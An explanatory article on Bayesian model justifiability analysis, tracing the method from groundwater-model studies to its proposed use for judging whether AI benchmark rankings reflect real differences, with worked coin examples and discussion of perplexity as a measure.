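# Bayesian model justifiability analysis as a check on AI benchmark rankings

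## Benchmark scores and Bayesian model comparison

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, for measuring what an AI system can do. People usually rank systems by the share of items each gets right. If one system scores 72% and another 70%, the first may be better, or the benchmark may have too few items to tell. Hydrologists developed Bayesian model justifiability analysis for a similar problem. They were choosing between models of groundwater flow and needed to know whether the amount of data they had could have identified the right one. Understanding the method requires knowing how much a benchmark score varies by chance and how Bayesian statistics compares hypotheses.

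Several groups act on these rankings. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, is addressed to evaluators, practitioners, procurers and developers. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, notes that leaderboards typically give no uncertainty estimates, so users such as buyers cannot judge whether an apparent gap is real. The problem is harder for safety evaluators because harmful outputs are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers one system that responds unsafely to 1% of prompts and another that does so for 0.5%. Test suites of 250 to 2,100 prompts would detect this improvement only 15% to 59% of the time.

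Machine-learning researchers use the word "model" for a trained network, while statisticians use it for a hypothesis about how data arise. *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* (MacKay, 2003) defines a model in the statistical sense as a prior distribution over some parameters plus the predictions that each parameter value implies. Below, "AI system" means an entry in a ranking, which consists of a trained network and its prompt, tools and settings. "Candidate model" means a statistical hypothesis that assigns a probability to every possible data set. For example, "these two AI systems are equally accurate" becomes a candidate model once someone specifies it in enough detail to give a probability for every pattern of passes and fails.

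### The score as a sample average

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar items. The score is then a sample average, like the result of an opinion poll, and it estimates the share of the whole population that the system would get right. If a system passes a share p of n independent items, the standard error of its score (the typical distance between the estimate and the true value) is

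√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a system scoring 70%, the standard error is 2.0 percentage points with 500 items and 6.5 points with 50. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, or roughly 4 points with 500 items and 13 with 50. A two-point lead on a 50-item benchmark means that one system answered one more item correctly than the other.

Both sizes are realistic. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, list SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, at 500 items, MLE-bench at 75 machine-learning competitions, and LiveBench at an average of 55 items per task. They show that the formula becomes unreliable with few items. In their simulations, nominal 95% intervals from 100 items contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. For a system that passes every item, the formula wrongly gives a standard error of zero.

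The sampling view assumes that a benchmark score is meant to estimate performance beyond the benchmark's own items. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on those exact items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar items. Someone who cares only about benchmark accuracy can ignore the role of chance in which items were included. Most users want generalized accuracy, since their own tasks are not in the benchmark.

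### Comparing two systems item by item

A simple way to compare two systems is to combine their standard errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. For scores of 72% and 70% on 500 items, the standard error of the difference is 2.9 points, which is larger than the 2-point difference.

This calculation discards information when both systems answered the same items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares it to judging two students by exams from different years, one of which may have been easier. If the students sat the same exam, its difficulty affects both and cancels out. A paired comparison therefore uses the difference between the two systems on each item. The gap in their scores comes entirely from the discordant items, which one system passes and the other fails.

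A lead of two points on 500 items means the first system passed ten more items than the second. If the systems disagree on 104 items, split 57 to 47, the standard error of the difference is 2.0 points, and the lead is about one standard error. If they disagree on only 20 items, split 15 to 5, the standard error drops to 0.9 points, and the same lead is more than two standard errors. Each system's published score could be the same in both cases.

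The first case is closer to what usually happens. Across more than 100,000 pairs of systems, Wang found that the paired standard error is typically about the same as the standard error of a single system's score. Part of the reason is that an AI system can answer the same item differently on different attempts. Pairing does not cancel that variation, but averaging over several attempts reduces it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the smallest statistically significant gap between two typical systems at 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging.

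Even so, detecting small gaps takes many items. Miller gives an example of a paired design with no variation between runs and moderately correlated scores. Detecting a three-point gap 80% of the time, at the conventional 5% false-positive rate, takes about 969 independent items. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so a two-point gap would take about 2,180.

For small benchmarks, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a more direct summary, the probability that one system's true accuracy exceeds the other's. If we assume beforehand that every accuracy between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and ignore the pairing, that probability is about 0.76 for scores of 72% and 70% on 500 items, and 0.59 on 50 items. This calculation assumes that each system has its own accuracy, which gives an exact tie zero probability. Checking whether "no difference" would explain the results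 just as well requires comparing this model with one in which both systems have the same accuracy.

### Evidence, posterior weight and the Bayes factor

Bayesian statistics expresses uncertainty as probability and revises it when data arrive. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before seeing the data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data given a hypothesis and specific parameter values. The posterior is the probability after seeing the data, obtained by multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the results sum to one.

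MacKay distinguishes two levels of inference. At the first, the analyst assumes one model and estimates its parameters. At the second, the analyst compares models. Because the right parameter values are unknown, the analyst scores how well each model predicted the data using its evidence, or marginal likelihood. This is the likelihood averaged over all the parameter values the model allows, weighted by the prior.

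evidence = ∫ (likelihood of the data given θ) × (prior for θ) dθ

A candidate's posterior weight is its prior probability times its evidence, divided by the sum of that product over all candidates. The Bayes factor is the ratio of two candidates' evidence. *Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995), the standard reference, gives the posterior odds as the Bayes factor times the prior odds. When the two prior probabilities are equal, the posterior odds equal the Bayes factor.

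*Very Short Introduction to Bayesian Model Comparison* (johnswentworth, 2019) compares two models of a coin that landed heads 16 times in 20 flips. In the first, the coin is fair. In the second, its bias is unknown, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely beforehand. The probability of the result is 0.0046 under the first model and 0.048 under the second, averaged over all possible biases, so the Bayes factor is about 10 in favour of the unknown bias. Someone who thought beforehand that fair coins were ten times as common as biased ones would now consider the two models about equally likely.

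### Why a flexible candidate loses when data are few

When the imbalance is milder than 16 heads in 20, the amount of data matters a great deal. In the table, only the number of flips changes, while the share of heads stays at 60% and the two candidates have equal prior probabilities.

| Flips | Heads | Evidence, fair coin | Evidence, unknown bias | Bayes factor for unknown bias | Posterior weight of unknown bias |
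|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 0.120 | 0.048 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.0108 | 0.0099 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 200 | 120 | 0.0010 | 0.0050 | 4.9 | 0.83 |
| 500 | 300 | 0.0000015 | 0.0020 | 1,290 | 0.999 |

At 20 flips the fair coin is ahead by 2.5 to 1, although a bias of 0.6 fits the data better than a bias of 0.5, because the unknown-bias candidate spreads its probability more widely. It gives each of the 21 possible head counts the same probability, 1/21, so counts from 6 to 14 get only 43% in total. The fair coin gives those counts 96%. Probabilities must sum to one, so a candidate that allows for almost any outcome cannot give much probability to the one that occurs. This is the Bayesian form of Occam's razor, the preference for the simpler of two explanations that fit. Averaging over possible biases already penalizes complexity, so no separate penalty is needed.

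MacKay splits the evidence into two factors: the likelihood at the best-fitting parameter value, and an "Occam factor" below one, which is roughly the share of the prior range that remains plausible after seeing the data. At 20 flips, the best-fitting bias makes the result 1.5 times as probable as a fair coin does, but the Occam factor is 0.26, and the product is 0.40. At 500 flips, the Occam factor falls to about 0.055 because the data constrain the bias more tightly, but the advantage in fit rises to a factor of about 24,000. As data accumulate, the penalty grows slowly, while the advantage of a candidate that really does fit better grows exponentially.

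The most common objection to the method is that the size of the penalty depends on the prior. A commenter on johnswentworth's post complained that the prior was arbitrary because it put half the probability on a perfectly fair coin. The reply was that most coins are close to fair, so the prior expressed an actual belief. The objection still matters where no such background knowledge exists. If the second candidate allowed only biases between 0.5 and 0.7, its evidence for 12 heads in 20 flips would be 0.157, and it would beat the fair coin by 1.3 to 1 instead of losing by 2.5 to 1. MacKay accepts this dependence and replies, correctly, that there is no inference without assumptions. A Bayes factor from a small data set is therefore of little use to a reader unless the priors are reported with it.

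Posterior weights also depend on which candidates are in the set. Schöniger (2016), in *Bayesian Assessment of Conceptual Uncertainty in Hydrosystem Modeling*, notes that adding a candidate changes the weights, because they must sum to one, but does not change the evidence of the existing candidates. With 12 heads in 20 flips, the fair coin has a weight of 0.72 when the unknown bias is the only other candidate. Adding the candidate with biases between 0.5 and 0.7 reduces that weight to 0.37. A high posterior weight therefore means that a candidate did better than the others in the set, all of which may be wrong, including the candidate itself.

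With few data, it can also be unclear why a simple hypothesis fits. Kass and Raftery give an example from basketball, using Larry Bird's shooting percentages from 44 games of the 1986–87 season, which Kass collected. The percentages ranged from 21% to 92%, yet the hypothesis that every shot had the same chance of success fitted fairly well. It was unclear whether it fitted because it was true or because the sample was too small to refute it. Unlike a significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence for "no difference" as well as against it. But the 20-flip row of the table has the same weakness, because a simple candidate can rank first merely when the data are too few for a more flexible one to overcome its penalty. Schöniger's justifiability analysis checks for this by generating data from each candidate in turn and seeing whether that candidate then ranks first.

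## The original analysis of four groundwater models

Groundwater modellers usually collect more data when they plan to use a more detailed model, but they had little guidance on how much data a given level of detail requires. In *Finding the right balance between groundwater model complexity and experimental effort*, Schöniger, Illman and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to work this out from the design of an experiment, before looking at its results. They assumed that a candidate model was true and worked out how much data it would need to rank first, whereas a Bayesian comparison normally ranks the candidates on a given data set. For a benchmark, the equivalent question is whether 500 items could reveal a difference between two AI systems if there were one.

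### The two-step procedure

The justifiability analysis itself uses only synthetic data.

1. The analyst chooses the candidates, gives each a prior for its unknown parameters, and specifies how large the measurement errors are likely to be. All candidates get the same prior probability.
2. The analyst takes one candidate, draws parameter values at random from its prior, and computes the measurements that it predicts. The synthetic data set has the same number and kind of measurements as the real experiment. The analyst repeats this many times.
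3. For each synthetic data set, the analyst calculates the posterior weight of every candidate, including the one that generated the data.
4. The analyst averages these weights over all the data sets from the same candidate, then repeats the process for the next candidate.

The averages form a table called the model confusion matrix. The entry for candidate k on data from candidate l is

W(k, l) = (1/N) × Σ P(candidate k | synthetic data set j from candidate l),

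where the sum runs over the N data sets that candidate l generated. Each column of the matrix belongs to one generating candidate and sums to one. The name comes from machine learning, where a confusion matrix shows how often a classifier mistakes one class for another.

Each diagonal entry of the matrix is a candidate's average weight on its own data. Every diagonal entry would be 100% with unlimited data and 25% with no data, because there are four candidates. Schöniger and colleagues call a candidate justifiable if it has the highest weight in its own column. They treat the size of that weight as the degree of justifiability, so a diagonal entry just above 25% would be very weak support.

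The analyst then ranks the candidates on the real measurements in the usual way and compares their weights with those in the matrix. Suppose a candidate averages nearly 100% on its own synthetic data but gets much less on the real data. The experiment could have identified this candidate if it were correct, so the drop indicates that its predictions do not match the real system. If a complex candidate averages only 30% on its own data, a low weight on the real data is only weak evidence against it.

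The two coin candidates described earlier, the fair coin and the coin of unknown bias, give a small example. For 20 flips, the matrix can be worked out exactly:

| Candidate | Average weight on data from the fair coin | Average weight on data from the unknown bias |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Unknown bias | 0.31 | 0.69 |

After 12 heads in 20 flips, the fair-coin model had a weight of 0.72, close to the 0.69 it averages when the coin really is fair. However, 0.69 is not far above the 0.50 it would have with no data, so 20 flips separate the two candidates only weakly.

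The averages also don't show how often the ranking is wrong. The fair coin ranks first whenever there are 7 to 13 heads, which happens 88% of the time with a fair coin but also 33% of the time with a coin of unknown bias. The flexible candidate therefore fails to rank first on its own data 33% of the time, compared with 12% for the simple one, even though their average weights are equal.

The equality holds for any two candidates with equal prior probabilities. If the candidates give probabilities p₁ and p₂ to a possible data set, the average weight that either one loses to the other is the sum of p₁p₂/(p₁ + p₂) over all possible data sets. Swapping the candidates leaves this sum unchanged, and it can never exceed one half. With only two candidates, neither can have a lower average weight than the other on its own data, so the useful information is how far the diagonal lies above one half.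 With three or more, a candidate can have a lower average weight than another in its own column. These results hold when the synthetic data include all the randomness that the candidates assume.

A diagonal entry can be low because the candidates make very similar predictions, or because there are too few data to overcome the penalty for a flexible candidate. Schöniger and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis with more data, or with a different kind of measurement, to find out which is the cause. If two candidates are nearly the same, the analyst can reduce their prior probabilities so that together they do not count double.

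### The sandbox experiment

The team tested the method on an artificial aquifer, a box of sand 193 cm long, 83 cm high and 10 cm deep. Walter Illman, a member of the team, had built it with other colleagues for an earlier experiment, using eleven kinds of sand in irregular layers. Pumping water out through one of its 48 ports lowers the water pressure elsewhere in the box. This drop, called drawdown, depends on the sand's hydraulic conductivity, or how easily water flows through it.

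The four candidates use the same equations for water flow but describe the conductivity differently.

- The homogeneous candidate has a single value for the whole box, and so one parameter.
- The zonated candidate has 19 zones, drawn by eye from the visible layers, with one value for each.
- The interpolated candidate has values at 120 points and fills in the space between them by a fixed rule.
- The geostatistical candidate lets the value vary randomly in each of 12,480 grid cells, with nearby cells tending to have similar values.

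The parameter counts exaggerate the difference between the interpolated and geostatistical models, because neighbouring cells cannot vary freely. The spread of a model's predictions is a better guide to its complexity. The team measured this spread after calibration, although the penalty in the evidence depends on the spread before calibration. For four further pumping tests, the standard deviation of the calibrated predictions was 0.06 cm for the homogeneous model, 0.20 cm for the zonated model, 0.22 cm for the interpolated model and 0.23 cm for the geostatistical model.

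Each pumping test supplied 35 usable measurements, and the team used up to six tests, or 210 measurements. The team assumed independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 cm. Measurement error accounted for at most half a centimetre of this, and the rest allowed for unknown flaws in the models.

No formula gives the evidence for models like these, so the team estimated it by running the homogeneous model with 200,000 random parameter sets and each of the others with 10 million, then averaging the likelihoods. It also generated 1,000 synthetic data sets from each model and analysed them for all 63 possible combinations of the six pumping tests. This required 252,000 Bayesian comparisons, but they took relatively little computing because the team reused the same simulations.

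The table gives the results for all six tests. The calibration error is the typical gap between the fitted predictions and the measurements used for fitting. The validation error is the same gap for four other pumping tests that the team held back.

| Candidate | Parameters | Average weight on its own synthetic data | Weight on the real data | Calibration error | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
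| Homogeneous | 1 | 100% | 0.3% | 0.42 cm | 0.52 cm |
| Zonated | 19 | 75% | 76% | 0.21 cm | 0.37 cm |
| Interpolated | 120 | no more than 50% | 17% | 0.17 cm | 0.33 cm |
| Geostatistical | 12,480 | 33% | about 6% | 0.17 cm | 0.34 cm |

One pumping test was enough to identify each of the two simplest models from data that model had generated. But one test left all four weights close to the initial 25% when the data came from the interpolated model. More tests raised the interpolated model's weight on its own data, but never above half.

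Even with all six tests, the geostatistical candidate ranked below the interpolated candidate on data that the geostatistical candidate had generated. The interpolated candidate has a similar structure but less freedom. Adding tests made this wrong ranking clearer. Schöniger and colleagues expect the ranking to reverse with enough data, but they warn that collecting that much could be impractical because measurements from the same aquifer are correlated.

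The way the team generated its synthetic data may partly explain this result. The paper describes drawing parameter values and computing the predicted drawdowns, but not adding measurement error, although the weights are calculated with an assumed error of 1 cm. Error-free data vary less than the candidates predict, which tends to favour the candidate with the narrower predictions. The 33% may therefore understate how well 210 real measurements could identify the geostatistical candidate.

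### Whether the winner fitted or was merely simple

On the real data, the zonated candidate ranked first at every data size. It passed 50% with two pumping tests and reached 76% with six. A candidate can rank first because it fits well, because it is simple, or both. The authors used three arguments to separate these explanations.

One approach was to look at the errors directly. The homogeneous model was simpler than the winner but fitted much worse, so simplicity alone was not enough to rank first. The interpolated and geostatistical models fitted slightly better than the winner. But the geostatistical model fitted almost no better than the interpolated one, which suggests that its extra flexibility was not useful here.

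The researchers also compared the real weights with the confusion matrix. The zonated candidate receives an average weight of 75% when it is true, and it received 76% on the real data. If the interpolated candidate were true, it should have received about twice the weight of the zonated one, but it received less than a quarter as much. They concluded that the real system behaves much like the zonated candidate.

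The match between 75% and 76% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 75% is an average over many data sets and the 76% comes from one experiment. The coin example shows that a single data set can favour the wrong candidate. A better check would be to count how many synthetic data sets from the interpolated candidate gave the zonated candidate a weight of 76% or more. If many did, the real result would not rule out the interpolated candidate.

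The third argument was an experiment in which the team replaced the 19 zones with 24 equal rectangles that ignored the visible layers. This candidate was about as simple as the original but had its boundaries in the wrong places. It ranked last at every data size, and with more than three pumping tests its weight fell below 5% while the interpolated candidate's weight was above 50%. Simplicity therefore did not compensate for the wrong structure. This is the most convincing of the three arguments because it changes the fit while keeping the complexity roughly constant.

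The interpolated candidate received only 17% of the posterior weight but predicted new data more accurately than the winner, with a validation error of 0.33 cm against 0.37 cm. Its 90% prediction intervals also contained more of the new measurements, 74% against 70%, although both figures are well below the intended 90%. Posterior weight reflects a candidate's predictions across its whole prior, so someone who only wants good predictions after calibration might reasonably choose the interpolated candidate.

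The ranking also depends on the assumed error of 1 cm, which is much larger than the calibration errors in the table. The likelihood divides squared errors by the assumed variance, so assuming 0.5 cm would have made every difference in fit count four times as much. This would have helped the two models that fitted best, but it would also have increased the penalty for their flexibility. Without redoing the calculation, it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

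### Later uses and extensions

The off-diagonal entries of the matrix show how easily one candidate model can be mistaken for another. In *Strategies for Simplifying Reactive Transport Models*, Schäfer Rodrigues Silva, Guthke and colleagues used these entries to look for a substitute that needs less computation than a detailed model of how nitrate breaks down in groundwater. They generated data from the detailed model and compared the weights of four simplified models. The simplified models could in principle reproduce the detailed model's predictions, but sensible ranges for their parameters were difficult to choose, and ranges that were too wide made the predictions too wide. Bayesian comparison can therefore penalize a model as complex even if it looks simpler because it leaves out a process.

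Brute-force estimates of evidence are impossible when a single simulation takes a day. Scheurer, Schäfer Rodrigues Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Surrogate-based Bayesian Comparison of Computationally Expensive Models*, faced this problem with models of bacteria that cause calcite to form in sand, which engineers can use to seal leaks. Their most detailed model took 16 to 42 hours per run. They replaced each model with a surrogate, a set of polynomials fitted to at most about two dozen runs, and corrected the weights for the surrogate's approximation error.

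They also added the measurements to the confusion matrix as an extra row and column, as if the data were another candidate, which put the synthetic analysis and the real ranking in one table. Among the three models, the one with the simplest chemistry ranked first on the real data at every data size. With the full data, its weight was 1.00, equal to its average on its own synthetic data and the best possible result under the original comparison. But when the measurements were included as a candidate, they received essentially all the weight, and the authors concluded that the full data clearly rejected all three models.

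The paper also concludes that the simplest model captures the physical system appropriately, which is hard to reconcile with that rejection. The original comparison cannot detect when every candidate is wrong, because posterior weights only compare the candidates with each other.

The extra row has a flaw, however, because a copy of the measurements fits them with no error, which no real model can do. Even the true process, with its parameters known exactly, would miss each of the 175 calcium measurements by a typical measurement error. If the errors are independent and normal, this alone would make its likelihood about e⁸⁷ times smaller than that of the copy. A low weight in this comparison is therefore weak evidence that a model is wrong. The models' developers provided better evidence in an earlier study, which concluded that at least one relevant process needed a more detailed description.

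The extended matrix gave a different result in *Numerical Investigation of Preferential Flow Paths in Enzymatically Induced Calcite Precipitation* (Kohlhaas, Hommel and colleagues, 2025), which compared two versions of a model. In one version, newly formed mineral sticks to the surrounding solid at once, and in the other it starts out floating in the water. On the experiment's data, each version received a weight of 0.24, and the data themselves received the remaining 0.52. The authors took this as support for both versions, with no reason to prefer either.

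When run with the same parameters, the two versions gave almost identical results over most of the range. This suggests that they tied because they are so similar, rather than because the experiment had too few data to separate them. The authors still caution that scarce experimental data limit what they can conclude. A model can come this close to an exact copy of the data only if the assumed errors are large compared with the misfit, and large assumed errors also make it harder to tell models apart.

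A companion study in Schöniger's dissertation compares each candidate with a hypothetical perfect model whose only misfit is measurement noise. This is a fairer standard than a copy of the data. If even the best candidate falls well short of it, the analyst should look for better candidates instead of choosing among the existing ones.

The main purpose of the companion study was to find out how much the weights depend on chance. The analyst adds new random errors to the measurements, recalculates the weights, and repeats this many times. If small changes within the expected error reverse the ranking, the analyst should not use that data set to select a model. In an application to models of soil and plants, the weights were highly sensitive to these errors. This method complements the confusion matrix, whose entries are averages and do not show how much the weight varies between data sets.

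Hydrologists have also built confusion matrices from scores other than evidence. Evidence scores a candidate before calibration, whereas the expected log predictive density scores it after calibration by averaging the log-likelihood over the posterior. For 12 heads in 20 flips, the log evidence is −2.12 for the fair coin and −3.04 for the coin of unknown bias. After calibration, the scores are −2.12 and −2.18, so the penalty for flexibility almost disappears. The expected log predictive density is useful to someone who will only use calibrated models, but it overrates flexible candidates when the same data are used for both fitting and scoring.

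The difference between the two scores is called relative entropy, and it measures how much the data changed the beliefs about the parameters. It is 0.86 for the unknown bias and zero for the fair coin, which has no parameters to estimate. A high value does not mean that a candidate is good, because a candidate that started with a wide prior can have a high relative entropy and still fit no better than one that was nearly right from the start.

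### What the method assumes

The groundwater and calcite studies rely on a common set of assumptions.

- **One of the candidates produced the data.** Schäfer Rodrigues Silva and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. It holds automatically for synthetic data, but not for real measurements.
- **The priors are realistic.** They affect the matrix twice, because the analyst draws the synthetic data from them and also uses them to calculate the evidence. A prior that is too wide generates implausible data sets and makes the candidate look more complex than it needs to be.
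- **The error model is right.** The sandbox study treated the errors of all 210 measurements as independent. If errors are correlated, the measurements contain less information than their number suggests, and the weights become too decisive. The authors recommend modelling the correlation where it matters.
- **The synthetic data resemble the real data.** They need the same number of measurements, taken under the same conditions and with the same sources of randomness.
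- **The candidates are distinct.** Two near-copies split the weight that one of them would have received alone, so both can appear poorly supported.
- **The prior probabilities of the candidates are reasonable.** Equal probabilities are the usual choice, but they favour any family of similar candidates that has several members in the set.
- **The numerical estimates are accurate.** The sandbox team checked that its weights had stabilized as it added simulations. Studies that use surrogates also depend on how well the surrogates imitate the original models.

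## Deciding what the candidate models are

The sandbox experiment compared four candidate groundwater models against the same 210 measurements. The evidence for each model measures its fit to those data, which the model did not produce. The AI systems on a leaderboard have no such data set to explain. Each system produces its own answers, and its score is the share that were right. A score of 72% is not the probability of any data set, so rescaling a leaderboard's scores to sum to one does not turn them into posterior weights.

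Another difference is that a Bayesian comparison with few measurements tends to favour the simple candidate, whereas a ranking based on few items tends to favour the lucky system, however simple or complex it is. If ten systems all had a true accuracy of 70% and their results were independent, the top one would score about 80% on average with 50 items and about 73% with 500.

A model confusion matrix requires candidates that all assign probabilities to the same data. For a benchmark, the candidates could be the AI systems, hypotheses about which of two systems is better, or statistical models of the whole table of passes and fails. All published uses of justifiability analysis appear to concern water, soil and other subsurface processes, so applying it to AI benchmarks in any of these ways is a proposal.

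### AI systems as distributions over text

An AI system writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picking one. It therefore assigns a probability to any text, as a candidate model must. Groundwater models need an extra assumption to get this far. Kohlhaas and colleagues, for example, used a covariance matrix of the measurement errors to turn their models' predictions into probabilities. For an AI system, the log-likelihood of a text is a sum over its tokens:

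log P(text | system) = Σ log P(token t | all earlier tokens, system)

With equal prior probabilities, even a small difference in log-likelihood per token quickly makes the posterior weights decisive. If one system's log-likelihood is 0.02 per token higher than another's, its likelihood over 1,000 tokens is e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as high.

However, the penalty for complexity disappears. It comes from averaging the likelihood over a prior, but training has already fixed every parameter of an AI system, so there is nothing to average over. A network with a trillion parameters is therefore penalized no more than one with a million. In the coin example, this is like replacing the coin of unknown bias with one whose bias is known to be 0.6. Getting 12 heads in 20 flips was 2.5 times as probable with the fair coin as with the coin of unknown bias, but it is 1.5 times as probable with a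 fixed bias of 0.6 as with the fair coin.

The matrix shows whether an analyst could tell which system wrote a text, but a benchmark user wants to know which system is better. To fill in a column, the analyst has one system write texts and calculates how strong the evidence is that it wrote them. No other candidate can have a higher expected log-likelihood on a system's own text, so with enough text, every system will rank first in its own column unless another system has exactly the same distribution. This includes a system that produces random words, which would be easy to recognize but would fail every benchmark item.

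Two systems that give every possible answer to an item with the same probability also pass it with the same probability. Systems that differ in accuracy must therefore differ in their answer probabilities, though systems with different answer probabilities can be equally accurate.

### A confusion matrix of 51 systems

*One Sequence Is Enough* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to identify AI systems from their output, contains a matrix of this kind. Companies that resell access to AI systems do not always supply the one they advertise, and users cannot easily check. The researchers asked systems to pick 294 whole numbers between 1 and 355 by first instinct, without tools. They collected 5,036 answers under 51 system labels, using prompts in Chinese, Japanese and English. They then trained a classifier on about 70% of the answers, used 15% to tune it, and tested it on the remaining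 756.

The classifier identified the source of 701 of the 756 test answers, or 93%. Always guessing the most common label would have been right 13% of the time. The team also retrained the classifier on only the first part of each answer to show how identification depends on the amount of data.

| Numbers observed | Answers traced to the right label |
|---|---|
| 32 | 50% |
| 64 | 71% |
| 128 | 84% |
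| 192 | 88% |
| 256 | 91% |
| 294 | 93% |

Of the 55 errors, 37 confused two systems from the same developer. When the classifier combined four answers from the same source, it was right 97% of the time, and all the remaining errors confused systems from the same developer. Similar systems stay hard to tell apart even when there is enough data to distinguish the others, much as similar groundwater models share their posterior weight.

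Giving the classifier more answers did not always help. It mistook Gemini 3.7 Flash for Gemini 3.8 Flash 57% of the time when given one answer and 78% when given five. It rarely made the opposite mistake. Its training data contained about twice as many answers from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which may have biased it, and the test set contained only 14 answers from Gemini 3.7 Flash.

This matrix differs from the hydrologists' version in three ways. It counts how often each label came first, whereas a model confusion matrix averages posterior weights. It uses a trained classifier instead of exact likelihoods, because users of commercial systems usually cannot obtain the probability of an arbitrary text. One of its 51 labels can also cover several AI systems as this comparison defines them, since the team merged versions that differed only in reasoning strength and did not control the system prompts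 or settings. But the classifier shares a central assumption with justifiability analysis, which is that every answer came from one of the candidates. It would therefore assign one of the 51 labels to an answer from any other system.

The picked numbers have no right answers, so near-perfect identification does not measure the models' quality. The classifier mistook about half of GPT-6 Astra's test answers for GPT-6.1 Sol's, and about 40% of GPT-6.1 Sol's for GPT-6 Astra's. The two models therefore have similar habits when picking numbers, but they could still differ widely in how well they write software.

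### Perplexity as a yardstick

If people wrote the text, the likelihood measures how well each AI system predicts human writing. Researchers usually report this as perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−log-likelihood ÷ number of tokens)

Lower perplexity is better. Its logarithm is the loss that developers minimize in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a network learns to predict a very large body of text. Comparing systems by perplexity is therefore close to comparing them by their posterior weights given human text, although none of the candidates wrote that text.

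Two leading developers disagreed about this measure in late 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI developers should use perplexity to compare their systems and to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards the abilities of modern AI as mostly a product of training a very good predictor of data. OpenAI published figures for 13 systems, measured on a fixed set of data from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

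Two weeks later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss an excellent research tool but pointed out that it does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which networks learn to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have about the same loss but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Kaplan's most telling example, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), is GPT-4.5, which has a lower loss than o3 but a capability score of only 137. The two measures therefore rank GPT-4.5 and o3 in opposite orders.

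The measures disagree for more than a few systems. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied open-weight reasoning systems. Among those with the same perplexity, capability scores rose over time about half as fast (95% interval 35% to 75%) as the scores of the best open-weight reasoning systems overall. Perplexity therefore does not capture a large share of the progress in this group, though Ivanov cautions that the result may not apply to closed frontier systems.

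Comparisons between developers have further problems. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) notes that perplexity depends on the data and on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of characters would largely remove the effect of the tokenizer, but the effect of the data remains as long as each developer uses private data. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan advises comparing only the shapes of the two companies' curves.

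The less accurate system can even have the better (lower) perplexity on questions with known answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that a more confident system has lower perplexity only if its accuracy has risen enough to match its confidence. Suppose two systems answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gets nine right and gives 99.9% probability to every answer it chooses, including the wrong one. The second gets seven right and gives 70% to every answer it chooses. The first has a perplexity of 2.00 and the second 1.84. The likelihood of the correct answers is about twice as high under the second system, although it made three times as many mistakes.

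A leaderboard of passes and fails ranks the first system higher, and most of its users want that ranking, though someone who will rely on a system's stated probabilities might reasonably prefer the second. Kaplan's examples are a strong reason not to replace benchmark scores with perplexity, but a weaker objection to Pachocki's proposal to track pretraining alongside other measurements.

### Hypotheses about which system is better

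Ranking systems A and B becomes a Bayesian comparison if the candidate models are statements about the two systems' results. The three candidates are that A is better, that there is no difference, and that B is better. Each candidate assigns a probability to the same data, the paired results on the benchmark's items.

As in the earlier paired comparison, only the discordant items carry information about the gap. "No difference" means that A is equally likely to win or lose each discordant item. "A is better" means that A wins more than half of them in the long run, and this candidate needs a prior for the unknown share. "B is better" is the same with A and B swapped. These candidates resemble those in the coin example, with discordant items in place of flips and the unknown bias split into two halves, one for each direction.

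The penalty for flexibility applies here too, because "A is better" spreads its probability over small and large leads. When discordant items are few, "no difference" can rank first even if A has won more of them and would top an ordinary leaderboard. For example, a 12 to 8 split, like 12 heads in 20 flips, would favour "no difference" by 2.5 to 1 over a lead of unknown direction and size.

The confusion matrix shows whether the benchmark has enough items for "A is better" to rank first when A really is better by an amount typical of the prior. If not, a high weight for "no difference" on the real results only shows that the benchmark is small. The size and internal design of the two networks do not matter here, because the parameters at issue describe the gap in performance. Calculating the weights requires explicit priors and a count of discordant items.

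The prior for the gap needs care because it defines what "better" means. If the prior is uniform over A's share of wins on the discordant items, from half to all, most synthetic data sets will contain leads much larger than those between neighbours on a real leaderboard. The diagonal entry will then be reassuringly high, although the benchmark could not detect a realistic lead. A prior concentrated on small leads makes the test harder and more relevant.

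The "no difference" model is hardly ever exactly true, because two separately trained systems almost certainly differ slightly in accuracy. It can still serve as an approximation when the gap is too small to matter to the user, as long as the analyst does not treat a high weight on it as proof that the systems are the same.

### Models of the whole score table

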